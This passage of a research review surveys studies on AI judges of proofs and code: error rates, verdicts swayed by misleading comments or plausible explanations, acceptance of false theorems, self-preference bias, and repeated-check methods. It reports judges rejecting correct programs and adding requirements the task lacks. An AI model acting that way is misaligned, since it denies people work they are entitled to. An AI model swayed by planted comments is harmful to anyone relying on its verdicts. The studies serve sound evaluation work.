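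Another case in the collection, about a greedy rule that hands out items one at a time as they arrive in random order, was much easier to confirm. Earlier researchers had shown that the rule would achieve at least 56.7% of the best possible total value if a certain conjecture was true. A counterexample with only three items disproves the conjecture. The items can arrive in six orders, few enough for anyone to check by hand. If the conjecture were true, a certain quantity summed over those orders would be at most 121.8, but the sum is 122.6. The greedy rule may still achieve 56.7%, but proving it will take a different argument.

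### Textbook proofs marked 0 or 1

In *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four models write proofs for 253 problems from a graduate textbook on randomized algorithms, which make some of their choices at random. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged every proof, including its own, giving 1 if the proof was correct, complete and rigorous, and 0 otherwise. The researchers gave it no reference solution and instructed it not to explain its mark.

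The published totals for Claude and Gemini don't add up to 253, so the totals in this table are sums of the chapter figures. "Failed" attempts probably include those that produced no proof within the 20-minute limit.

| Model | Marked correct | Marked wrong | Failed | Correct, out of all 253 | Correct, out of the marked proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 168 | 79 | 6 | 66.4% | 68.0% |
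| Gemini 3 Pro | 157 | 43 | 53 | 62.1% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5 | 120 | 113 | 20 | 47.4% | 51.5% |
| Grok 4 | 84 | 36 | 133 | 33.2% | 70.0% |

Claude has the highest overall score, but Gemini and Grok both score higher than Claude on the proofs that the judge marked. The overall ranking therefore depends partly on how often each model produced a proof.

Human reviewers were to check a random 20% of the marks. If they disagreed with no more than a fifth of that sample, the team would accept the rest. Otherwise, it would run the marking again. The main text doesn't report how often the reviewers disagreed.

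A tolerance of 20% is wide compared with Claude's lead over Gemini, which is about four points. If a fifth of the marks on Claude's 247 proofs (about 49) were wrong, its true score could be anywhere from 47%, if all the mistakes were false acceptances, to 86%, if they were all false rejections.

The scores would be easier to interpret if the judge's error rates were known. If a share s of the proofs is correct, and the judge has a false acceptance rate f and a false rejection rate r, then the share it marks as correct is

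s(1 − r) + (1 − s)f.

In Gonzalez and colleagues' study of university proofs, GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38% of the incorrect proofs and rejected about 9% of the correct ones. If the marks for Claude's proofs had the same error rates, the 68% in the last column would mean that only about 57% of those proofs were correct. If both error rates were 10%, about 73% would be correct.

Claude passed 23 of its own 26 proofs for Chapter 7 but only 11 of 28 for Chapter 8, and the other three models' pass rates also fell. The problems may have become harder, or the judge may have marked some kinds of proof more strictly. Each proof has only a score of 0 or 1, so a reader would have to check the proofs again to find out which explanation is right.

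### Human and AI graders side by side

*GTBench* reports how well its judge agreed with its three human graders on the 11 graduate-level problems. The problems are in graph theory, the mathematics of networks, which many algorithms rely on. Five models answered each problem twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt to reason step by step. The judge, GPT-4o, and the human graders all saw a reference proof.

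| Average Cohen's kappa | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Between two human graders | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Between a human grader and the AI judge | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The experts agreed with each other more than with the judge, but only slightly more on the step-by-step answers. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.83, so a judge could look better or worse depending on which expert's marks a researcher used.

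On the plain prompt, the judge passed 18 of the 55 proofs, and the human graders passed about 14 on average. The difference came from the weaker models. The judge passed 82% of GPT-5's proofs, and the human graders passed 81% on average. For Mistral Large 3's proofs, the judge passed 27% and the human graders averaged 12%.

The judge could also be too harsh. With the step-by-step prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers averaged about 7,600 words. The judge rejected all 11, while the human graders passed 18% on average. The graders had trouble finding the main argument in these answers.

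The benchmark has 21 easier problems on algorithms and graph structure, such as listing the order in which a standard search visits the points of a network. The judge was given the exact answer to each problem, but its agreement with a human grader (kappa) was only 0.62 with the plain prompt and 0.58 with the step-by-step prompt. A newer judge would probably do better, since this task mostly requires comparing two answers.

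In university courses, a grade can depend heavily on local custom. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines 30 students' answers to a difficult proof question in an undergraduate computer science course on economics and computing. The proofs may therefore not be about algorithms. The question had five parts, each building on the previous ones. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate assistant and an AI grader marked each answer separately. The AI grader used OpenAI's o3-mini and had the marking scheme and the instructor's solution.

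This table shows how often two graders chose the same grade for the quality of the solution:

| | Graduate and undergraduate assistants | Graduate assistant and AI | Undergraduate assistant and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part | 96.7% | 100% | 96.7% |
| Last part | 93.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| All five parts | 86.7% | 67.3% | 62.7% |

When the two assistants disagreed, it was often because one had missed an error. The AI grader often detected a real mistake but penalised it more heavily than the assistants did. It also took off marks when students left out steps the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes when they used a different approach from the instructor's. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using such a system to point out possible problems and having a person decide the grade.

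The AI's comments were more useful than its grades. Thirteen other teaching assistants ranked anonymous feedback from the AI, the graduate assistant and the undergraduate assistant, along with the option of writing their own. In the 81 rankings that included all four options, the AI's feedback came first 28 times and last 23 times. The graduate's feedback came first 25 times, the undergraduate's 15 times and writing new feedback 13 times. For answers on which neither the graduate nor the undergraduate had commented, the thirteen assistants preferred writing their own feedback to using the AI's by 60 to 52. They often found the AI's comments on correct solutions too long.

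A judge that flags every skipped step may be annoying in a course where everyone knows which steps students can skip. For a new algorithm, flagging them may be worth some false alarms, because a skipped step could be false. Folklore results caused a similar problem in the STOC trial, since a judge that doesn't recognize a standard fact can't easily tell an accepted shortcut from a gap.

### The test that is still missing

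The most direct test would have experts label a large set of correctness proofs for contest algorithms, then have AI judges grade the same proofs without a reference solution. None of the studies described here did this, though others may have. The judges tested by Hadhoud and colleagues and by Gonzalez and colleagues had official editorials or rubrics. Cao and colleagues' judge had neither, but its scores were published without expert marks for comparison. PAT also had no reference solutions, but nobody knows how many of the STOC papers it passed contain errors.

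The test would need correct proofs as well as many wrong ones. If a judge accepts about 20% of wrong proofs, estimating that rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 250 wrong proofs. Hadhoud and colleagues had only seven wrong editorials.

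## Which errors do AI judges make, and what misleads them?

AI judges misread short programs much less often than they did two years ago, but they still accept proofs with gaps and reject correct ones over trivial faults. The most detailed count of their mistakes comes from university proofs that experts labelled for Kong and colleagues. These proofs cover general mathematics, and few concern algorithms.

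The table shows the main flaws in the wrong proofs that GPT-5.5 and the much weaker Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted. The last column covers 94 failed proofs that GPT-5.5 wrote itself.

| Main flaw in the proof | Accepted by GPT-5.5 | Accepted by Intern-S2 | GPT-5.5's own failed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: a leap, circular argument, false claim or miscalculation | 66% | 61% | 28% |
| Structure: an incomplete argument or a wrong reference to an earlier step | 22% | 24% | 2% |
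| Strategy: the wrong goal or a misread problem | 10% | 14% | 44% |
| Assumption: an unsupported premise or misapplied theorem | 1% | 2% | 13% |
| Other | 1% | 0.4% | 14% |

Kong and colleagues conclude that judges struggle with flaws that show up only when they examine the whole argument. The table is weak evidence for this. Its percentages are almost the same for both judges, although one accepted more than twice as many wrong proofs as the other, so the percentages may mostly reflect which flaws were common in the collection. To find out which flaws are hardest to spot, researchers would need to know how many proofs contained each flaw and how many of those the judges caught.

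The last column suggests that a model can miss a kind of flaw that it rarely produces. Only two of GPT-5.5's own failures were mainly structural, but it accepted 25 proofs with structural flaws.

Missing steps also caused most of the errors made by the cheap judge that Petrov and colleagues used on competition problems. It made 13 mistakes on 200 solutions, and ten of those mistakes were accepting a solution that left out an important step.

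### How a flaw can hide in an argument about an algorithm

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, describe four kinds of flaw that a judge would have to find. Their categories come from the mistakes of models that write proofs, and they don't measure how often judges miss each kind. The main source was First Proof, a set of ten questions from mathematicians' own unpublished research. The strongest public models of the time failed on nearly all of them, and the mathematicians explained what had gone wrong. Models have become much better at research mathematics since then, but a judge still has to look for the same flaws:

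- **An invented source.** The model cites a paper or lemma that doesn't exist.
- **A false claim presented as common knowledge.** In one answer, the model called a false statement "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" and reasoned correctly from it to a wrong conclusion.
- **A different problem.** In some answers to another question, the model replaced the polynomials it had been asked about with related ones, which turned the question into one with a known solution.
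- **Parts that may not fit together.** One proof showed that a surface can be smoothed near each of its corners, but never checked that the separate changes agree where they overlap.

The next table gives invented examples of such flaws in arguments about algorithms, as well as examples of an omitted case, an unproved time bound and a program that differs from the algorithm in the proof.

| Flaw | Argument | What goes wrong |
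|---|---|---|
| False claim presented as common knowledge | The greedy coin rule is well known to work if each coin is worth at least twice the next smaller one. | With coins 1, 10 and 25, it pays 30 with six coins instead of three. |
| Theorem used outside its conditions | Dijkstra's algorithm, which never revises a distance once it has settled it, finds the cheapest route. So it also works when some roads have a negative cost. | A to B costs 2, A to C costs 3, and C to B costs −2. The algorithm settles on 2 for reaching B from A, but going through C costs 1. |
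| Different problem | The table method finds the fewest coins. (The proof allows unlimited coins, but the problem supplies one of each.) | With one coin each of 1, 3 and 4, it pays 6 as 3 + 3, which isn't allowed. |
| Parts that don't fit together | To find the two closest points on a line, find the closest two in each half and take the better pair. | For points 0, 4, 5 and 9, the answer is a distance of 4, but 4 and 5 are only 1 apart. |
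| Omitted case | To find the largest sum of one or more neighbouring numbers, drop any stretch with a negative total and restart from zero. | For −3, −1, −2, it gives 0. The right answer is −1. |
| Unproved time bound | Removing duplicates from a list of n numbers takes n steps, one lookup for each number. | Each lookup scans every number kept so far. A list of 100,000 different numbers takes about five billion comparisons. |
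| Code that differs from the proof | Each coin is used at most once because the table is filled from the largest amount down. (The code fills it from the smallest up.) | The program uses a single coin of 3 twice to pay 6. |

In most of these examples, the reasoning after the mistake is sound, so a judge that only checks whether each step follows from the previous one would find nothing wrong. To catch the coin table's mistake, for instance, the judge would have to reread the problem and notice that there is only one of each coin.

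Testing can also miss a false time bound, because a slow program still gives the right output on small inputs. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the official tests for a contest program missed a loop whose running time grows with the square of the input size.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also tried to catch unsupported claims automatically. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight proofs for three of the First Proof questions, and found an unsupported claim in every one. A program then picked out sentences with phrases such as "well-known" or "clearly", and a smaller Gemini model judged whether each sentence made a claim that still needed a proof.

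The judge saw only the sentences that a program had selected, and it caught four of the eight flawed proofs. The program hadn't selected any sentences from the other four. Three of those four applied known results in settings that the results don't cover, without any telltale phrase. All five of the judge's warnings were correct, but the sample contained no sound proofs, so it couldn't show how often the method would raise a false alarm on one.

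### Misreading a program

An AI judge that checks code without running it has to work out what the program does. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested how well eight models do this. The models read 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions and decided whether each matched a written description. The researchers compared these verdicts with test results.

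GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, but it accepted 50% of the wrong Java functions and 35% of the wrong Python ones. It also rejected 28% of the correct Java functions and 54% of the correct Python ones.

To find out why the judges made mistakes, the team examined 15 false acceptances and 15 false rejections by each judge. In 37% of the false acceptances, the judge had missed wrong behaviour, such as the absence of a check that the description required. In 32%, it had too little information about the surrounding code, and in 27% the description was ambiguous. In many of these cases the judge lacked information it needed, so better reading alone wouldn't have prevented the error.

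Hallucination was the most common cause of false rejection, at 33%. The judge criticised statements that weren't in the function, or reported that something was missing when it was there. In another 19% of cases, it misunderstood a statement in the code.

The team then took 332 functions that GPT-4-turbo had correctly accepted and made two new versions of each, one with a bug and one that behaved exactly like the original. GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of the buggy Python versions, but it also rejected 36% of the harmless ones, so some of its success at catching bugs was probably luck.

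Newer judges are much better at this. Deng and colleagues tested them on 900 C++ programs that five language models and five human programmers had written for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. One-third of the programs were correct. The judge had to give a verdict on each program. If it rejected one for any reason other than a failure to compile, it also had to write code to generate an input that makes the program fail. On the harder problems, Claude Opus 4.8 did this successfully for 87.6% of the wrong programs without running any code.

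Weaker models still often reject a program without finding its fault. Deng and colleagues also used 1,046 programs from another contest site. Each had passed the standard tests before a user found an input that broke it. Without tools, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected 87.6% of these programs but found a breaking input for only 10.9%. When it could run code, it rejected only 67.4% but found a breaking input for 31.5%. All the programs were wrong, so counting only the verdicts would make the judge look worse with tools, even though it found nearly three times as many faults.

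An AI judge can give a working counterexample but a wrong or empty explanation. Three competitive programmers checked 400 explanations by Arbiter, a version of the Qwen model trained as a judge. Among programs that compiled, 71.6% of the correct explanations came with a working counterexample, as did 10.3% of the wrong or empty ones. Of the 163 explanations that correctly identified a bug, 82% located its cause and 54% suggested a fix.

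### Rejecting correct work

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, March 2026) tested whether more elaborate prompts make judges too critical. It used more than 700 short programming tasks, each with one correct and one buggy solution. The simplest prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement. The second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no.

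The table shows the percentage of correct programs that three of the five models rejected on the two larger benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The last column comes from a later experiment in the same paper that used the longest prompt again.

| Model and benchmark | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Longest prompt, later experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 70.7% |
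| GPT-4o, MBPP | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MBPP | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% | 30.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% | 61.2% |

The effect on GPT-4o is large and appears in both experiments. Its false acceptance rate on these benchmarks also fell to zero, so the longer prompts made it stricter with all programs. Gemini's increase disappears in the later experiment, and Claude's results on MBPP barely change.

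The prompts required the models to give a verdict before explaining it, so the results don't show that reasoning through a problem first makes a judge too strict.

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons AI judges gave for 4,190 false rejections. In 48% of them, the judge claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. The judge added a requirement that wasn't in the task in 14% and misread the task in 12%. In 13%, it wrongly claimed an error at a boundary, such as "less than" where the program needed "at most". Some of these rejections may have been reasonable, since Jin and Chen acknowledge that a task description can have more than one plausible meaning.

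Some explanations contradicted the verdict. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check each explanation against its verdict, and it found 61 contradictions in its own answers and 147 in Gemini's. In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, it rejected a program that it described as correct in its explanation. In 88% of Gemini's, it accepted a program despite pointing out defects. Contradictions were uncommon, since each model judged over 1,400 programs with each prompt.

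Even when the models correctly rejected a buggy program, they sometimes misdiagnosed the bug. They identified the right type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. Their explanations matched the symptom more than 90% of the time, but this may not have been difficult, because the symptom was often just a wrong output.

When a judge rejected a program and proposed a fix, Jin and Chen ran both versions on tests. They overturned the verdict if the original passed and the fix made no useful difference. On HumanEval, this cut the models' average false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3%. But the tests included the benchmark's own, and a new algorithm may not have tests already written for it.

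Some 2026 models still reject too much correct work. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), a general comparison of judge prompts, a longer prompt changed 16.1% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's verdicts from true to false and cut its accuracy from 99.6% to 82.3%. The longer prompt changed only 2% of GPT-5.5's verdicts in this way and cut its accuracy from 100% to 98%.

The results from Deng and colleagues imply that even Claude Opus 4.8 rejected many correct programs. On the harder problems, two-thirds of the programs were wrong. Opus broke 87.6% of these, so it must have rejected at least that share. But only 82.4% of its verdicts across all the programs were right, which means it rejected at least 28% of the correct ones.

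However, Opus was too lenient on the university proofs from Kong and colleagues and accepted most of the wrong ones. The tasks and prompts were very different, but a model that is strict on programs may not be strict on proofs.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that judges checking the work of AI agents against a list of requirements sometimes accepted partial evidence and sometimes added requirements that weren't on the list. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps.

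AI judges can also reject correct reasoning because the approach is unfamiliar. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, found that they occasionally rejected correct competition solutions with uncommon notation or derivations. The same could happen with a new algorithm, whose proof may not resemble anything in the training data. Still, 60–65% of the errors by the three best small judges were false acceptances.

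### Comments and explanations that sway the verdict

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), Moon, Hwang and colleagues tested whether AI judges respond to features that don't affect how a program runs. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 problems from AtCoder's beginner contests, each with one correct and one wrong program. They made six kinds of change to comments, variable names and unused code.

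GPT-4o's largest drop, 26.7 percentage points, came from comments that misdescribed the task, and applies only to correct Java programs. The same comments made GPT-4o better at rejecting wrong programs. The table compares this result with the effect of a comment claiming that the code is correct.

| Judge and Java programs | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
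| GPT-4o, original programs | 86.5% | 63.3% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4o, comments misdescribe the task | 59.8% | 78.5% | 69.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original programs | 61.7% | 84.8% | 73.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, comment claims the code is correct | 79.3% | 65.5% | 72.4% |

The comments mainly changed how willing the judges were to accept a program. They had much less effect on average accuracy, so looking only at the average can hide a serious problem. Claude's average accuracy fell by less than one point, but its false acceptance rate more than doubled, from 15.2% to 34.5%.

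Those judges are now old, and the follow-up evidence on code is limited. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had two small open-weight models and one GPT model choose the better of two pieces of code, and added irrelevant notes about the code to the prompt. The GPT model's largest drop was in choosing between sets of tests, where its accuracy fell from 77.5% to 62.5%.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with explanations in newer models, though the task was to judge answers to questions about images. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, they showed 14 judges the same answers with and without an explanation. Of the 180 answers in the main test, 96 were wrong.

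Like the comments on code, plain explanations supporting an answer made the judges more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation and 29.7% with one. For correct answers, the rejection rate fell from 23.3% to 12.6%. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points. Deliberately persuasive explanations had no more effect than plain ones.

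The content of the explanation seems to matter. Generic text that didn't support the answer made judges slightly more likely to reject the answer, and an explanation for a different question made them much more likely to reject it.

The effect was weaker in proprietary models than in open-weight ones, and two recent models didn't show it in the main test. With a plain explanation, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate for wrong answers rose from 61.5% to 67.7%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28.1% to 38.5%. However, explanations did sway Luna on a separate set of questions.

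These results may not carry over to proofs. A judge can check an explanation of an image against the image, but in a proof the explanation is what the judge has to assess. A plausible argument could mislead a judge even more easily in a proof, because nothing outside the argument directly contradicts it. In the ETH Zurich exam, human graders also found confident but wrong arguments the hardest to mark.

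### Going along with a false claim

Someone who asks a model to check a proof usually presents the conclusion as true. *BrokenMath* (2025) tests how models respond when it is false. The researchers used a language model to turn real theorems into plausible but false statements, then asked other models to prove them. The best response was to disprove the false statement and recover the original theorem.

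The models were more likely to accept a false statement when they struggled to solve the original problem. This is worrying for new algorithms, because people are most likely to want help with the ones that are hardest to analyse. But the experiment tested the models as proof writers, and a judge told to look for errors may be more sceptical.

MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, uses a similar test. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a model gets no points if it treats the false statement as true and tries to prove it, and two points if it explicitly notes that the statement is false or that the proof works only after a change. It gets one point for responses in between, such as admitting that it can't prove the statement but not pointing out that it is false.

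This scoring doesn't measure the quality of the mathematics. A model could get full marks for noting that the greedy rule fails for coins 1, 3 and 4 without finding an amount, such as 6, on which it fails. For an algorithm, asking for a counterexample would be a stricter test.

### Favouring a related model

An AI judge might favour a proof written by a model from the same company. The evidence for this is weak, and none of the following studies tested proofs.

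Crupi and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo slightly favoured its own code. The share of its own Java functions that it accepted was 41 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. The gap was 35 points for functions written by GPT-3.5-turbo and 19 to 30 points for those by other models. The difference was statistically significant, but the team classed its size as negligible. They found no such preference in the other judges they considered reliable enough to compare.

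All eight judges appeared to overrate AI-written code and underrate human-written code, but the comparison isn't fair. All the human-written functions in the study passed the tests, so a judge could only underrate them. Many of the AI-written functions failed, which gave the judges many chances to overrate them.

Studies of other kinds of text disagree on whether judges give higher scores to models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that older GPT and Claude judges tended to do this, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared answers from three model families and found no such preference in any of them.

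Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Judges Matters* that a judge's bias toward its own model's answers is hard to measure, partly because a strong model's answers may simply be better. They therefore compared how judges from four older open-weight model families rated the same answers. In 9,312 comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, each family got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other families' judges. Much of this preference was associated with how predictable the text was to the judge.

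The order of the answers caused a bigger problem. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases.

The closest evidence for algorithms is Zhang's small experiment with two large models. It showed no clear difference between how the models judged their own programs and how they judged each other's.

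## Do repeated checks, special training or more detailed proofs make judges reliable?

Repeated checks, special training and more detailed proofs can each lower an AI judge's error rate, sometimes by more than half, but more checks of the same kind often miss the errors that remain. Most of the evidence comes from general mathematics, from school olympiads to research papers. A few experiments deal instead with programs or explanations of contest solutions.

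### Several verdicts on one proof

Suppose three judges each accept 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, all three accept a wrong proof only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) and a correct proof 72.9% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). In the earlier example of 1,000 proofs with 50 correct ones, a single judge accepted 45 correct proofs and 95 wrong ones. Requiring all three to accept a proof would leave about 36 correct proofs and one wrong one.

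If all three judges accept the same 10% of wrong proofs, the second and third judges catch nothing that the first missed. The last column of this table shows an intermediate case, where all three accept the same 5% of wrong proofs and their other mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted, independent errors | Wrong proofs accepted, half of each judge's mistakes shared |
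|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| At least two of three accept | 97.2% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All three accept | 72.9% | 0.1% | 5.0% |

Adding judges can't reduce the share of wrong proofs accepted below 5%. A panel of twelve judges who all had to agree would still accept that share, and it would accept only 28% of correct proofs.

Repeated checks by an AI judge share many of their mistakes. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs that the weaker GPT-OSS-120B had written for two hard olympiad problems. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 passed seven. If each verdict had an independent 7-in-48 chance of being wrong, a majority vote of five would pass about one proof. But voting over five verdicts didn't fix the problem, and neither did showing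 GPT-5 a reference solution.

Different models also fail on the same proofs. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) asked three Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol to label every step of 200 proofs as correct or incorrect. Each model mislabeled at least one step in 20% to 28% of the proofs. If their errors were independent, all four would be expected to fail together on less than one proof, but they did so on 26. Some proofs are harder than others, and some of the 26 may have wrong reference labels, because an automatic process produced those labels.

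Having the same judge check a proof repeatedly helps up to a point. When Mahdavi and colleagues used a judge to pick the best of eight proofs, its choices improved with more verdicts per proof, up to about 32. Averaging the scores of different judges usually did no better than using the best judge alone.

### Finding an error and confirming it

Voting also lets people choose how strict a judge should be. With 16 verdicts, they can reject a proof after one objection, or only after ten. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares methods by how many wrong proofs they reject while rejecting at most 5% of the correct ones. This measure suits research, where correct proofs are rare and an expert reads whatever the judge passes.

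Their own method, OSVerify, is based on the assumption that a model can confirm a specific error more easily than it can find one. A model splits the proof in two, then splits each half again. It looks for errors in the whole proof and in every part, always with the full text available. The model then examines each suspected error separately, 16 times, each time calling it unreal, minor or substantial. The proof's score is the highest share of "substantial" verdicts that any suspected error receives. For the false coin proof, the model might object in the first stage that "shortest payment" has no definition and that no part of 3 + 3 makes 4. In the second stage, it should dismiss the first objection as minor and confirm the second.

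The table shows the share of wrong proofs that GPT-OSS-120B rejected under the 5% limit. A zero means that the method rejected too many correct proofs and could stay within the limit only by accepting every proof.

| Method | Putnam contest | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote over 16 verdicts | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
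| OSVerify with a trained second stage | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

OSVerify also beat voting on the First Proof solutions when both used the same amount of computing, so its advantage there doesn't come only from making more calls. If one proof in twenty were correct, an expert would, at these rates, read about 14 proofs for every correct one after voting and about 9 after OSVerify.

These figures are probably a little optimistic, because Nie and colleagues set each method's strictness using the same proofs they tested it on. The First Proof set has only 35 correct proofs, so the 5% limit allows one false rejection, and one in 35 is compatible with a true false-rejection rate of up to about 15%. However, the team deliberately chose weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the judge, and a stronger model would probably catch more errors. Even the best version in the table accepted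 38% of the wrong First Proof solutions.

### Twelve checks that found nothing

*On The Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026) proves a conjecture that had been open for over 50 years about elliptic curves, a central subject in number theory. An earlier draft contained a mistake that, according to Nie and colleagues, human readers and twelve rounds of AI review missed before OSVerify found it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) adds that the mistake affected three places and that OSVerify suggested fixes.

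If each of the twelve rounds had an independent 50% chance of finding the mistake, the chance that all of them would miss it is 1 in 4,096. With a 20% chance per round, it is about 7%. The reviewers were therefore probably either very unlikely to notice this mistake or blind to it in the same way. A stronger model doesn't seem to explain OSVerify's success, since it ran on GPT-5.6 Sol while some of the earlier reviews used the newer GPT-6 Astra. (The two accounts disagree about which other models took part.)

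Liu describes a similar case in which OSVerify found a major error in an AI-assisted manuscript. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found no errors. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof. It also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that the team gave it. Experts confirmed those mistakes, although the papers' main conclusions still held after the corrections.

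OSVerify's own authors report all these cases, and Liu is also an author of the elliptic curve paper. The cases are good evidence that a different kind of check can find errors that repeated reviews miss, but weak evidence of how often this happens. A fair comparison would also include the papers where OSVerify missed an error or raised a false alarm.

### Breaking a proof into parts

The simplest way to make a judge more thorough is to have it check every step and accept the proof only if every step passes. Mahdavi and colleagues tried this with GPT-OSS-120B on ProofBench. The share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 74% to 89%, but the judge accepted only 36% of the correct proofs, down from 79%. Small error rates add up over many steps. If a judge wrongly objects to 3% of sound steps, and its errors are independent, a correct 30-step proof has only a 40% chance of passing.

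*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that an AI agent built to check individual steps judged 18 of 21 proofs correctly. Twenty-one proofs are too few to tell whether the agent avoids this problem.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, rewrite the proof before checking it. Their method has four steps:

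1. A language model divides the proof into modules, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. It can then compare the new version with the original and correct any differences.
2. The model checks each module separately, taking for granted the conclusions of the other modules that this one uses.
3. Another call to the model sorts the objections and drops the ones that are too minor for the chosen level of strictness.
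4. The system repeats the check several times and rejects the proof if any run finds an error.

In the coin proof, one module would be the claim that if a shortest payment of at least 4 uses only 1s and 3s, some of its coins add up to 4. This claim is much easier to test on its own than as half a sentence in a smooth argument, and the payment 3 + 3 refutes it. But a model that rewrites a proof might also repair a mistake without saying so, or introduce a new one, so the first step includes a comparison with the original.

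The hardest test used research problems from the second round of First Proof, for which mathematicians had refereed solutions by four AI systems. Barkallah and colleagues left out one system whose proofs were full of errors, and kept only solutions on which the referees agreed. This left 16 proofs, 13 of them flawed, with 24 known errors. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors using the new method and 54% when it read the original proof. In both cases, about three-quarters of its objections matched a referee's. Repeating the check raised the share of errors found to 71% with the new method and barely changed it with the original proof.

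In a single run, the method found about three more of the 24 errors, and GPT-5.5 also decided which objections matched the referees'. The test included only three correct proofs, too few to measure how often the method rejects a sound one.

Broader support comes from 100 mathematics papers whose authors later corrected an error. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the new method found more of the known errors than a direct reading did, and raised fewer objections that matched none of them. Both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

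### Training a judge on labelled proofs

Researchers can also train a model specifically to judge proofs, usually by reinforcement learning that rewards it for reaching the right verdict.

Mahdavi and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on about 3,000 proofs that people had labelled for the Open Proof Corpus. They then tested it on 204 other contest proofs, few of them correct, and on solutions to problems with a known final answer. Half of those solutions had the right answer. Each figure in the table uses a majority vote of five.

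| Qwen3-30B | Correct proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that were correct | Right-answer solutions accepted | Accepted solutions with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, untrained | 100% | 23% | 67% | 60% |
| Strict prompt, untrained | 87% | 58% | 16% | 65% |
| Ordinary prompt, trained | 95% | 54% | 17% | 63% |

Training more than doubled the share of accepted proofs that were correct, but a stricter prompt raised it about as much. In the last column, training made no difference larger than the noise. Mahdavi and colleagues think the model mainly became stricter and learned to recognise signs of a bad proof, such as missing justifications, without understanding the mathematics much better.

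A larger and more varied training set seems to help more. For *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected contest problems and had four models write proofs, reword existing ones and fill in steps that the team had removed. Three models then gave five verdicts on each proof, and the team kept only proofs with unanimous verdicts. People checked samples from 30 groups of proofs and threw out 12 of the groups. In the groups they kept, they agreed with the models on an average of 94.3% of the proofs.

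After training on about 20,900 examples, the largest version judged 82.4% of 238 new proofs correctly, up from 72.5%. The smallest version improved from 71.6% to 76.8%. Based on the published figures, the smallest version appears to have rejected about 57% of wrong proofs after training, up from about 44%, while accepting about 90% of correct proofs both before and after. It therefore got better at telling wrong proofs from correct ones, but it still accepted over 40% of the wrong ones.

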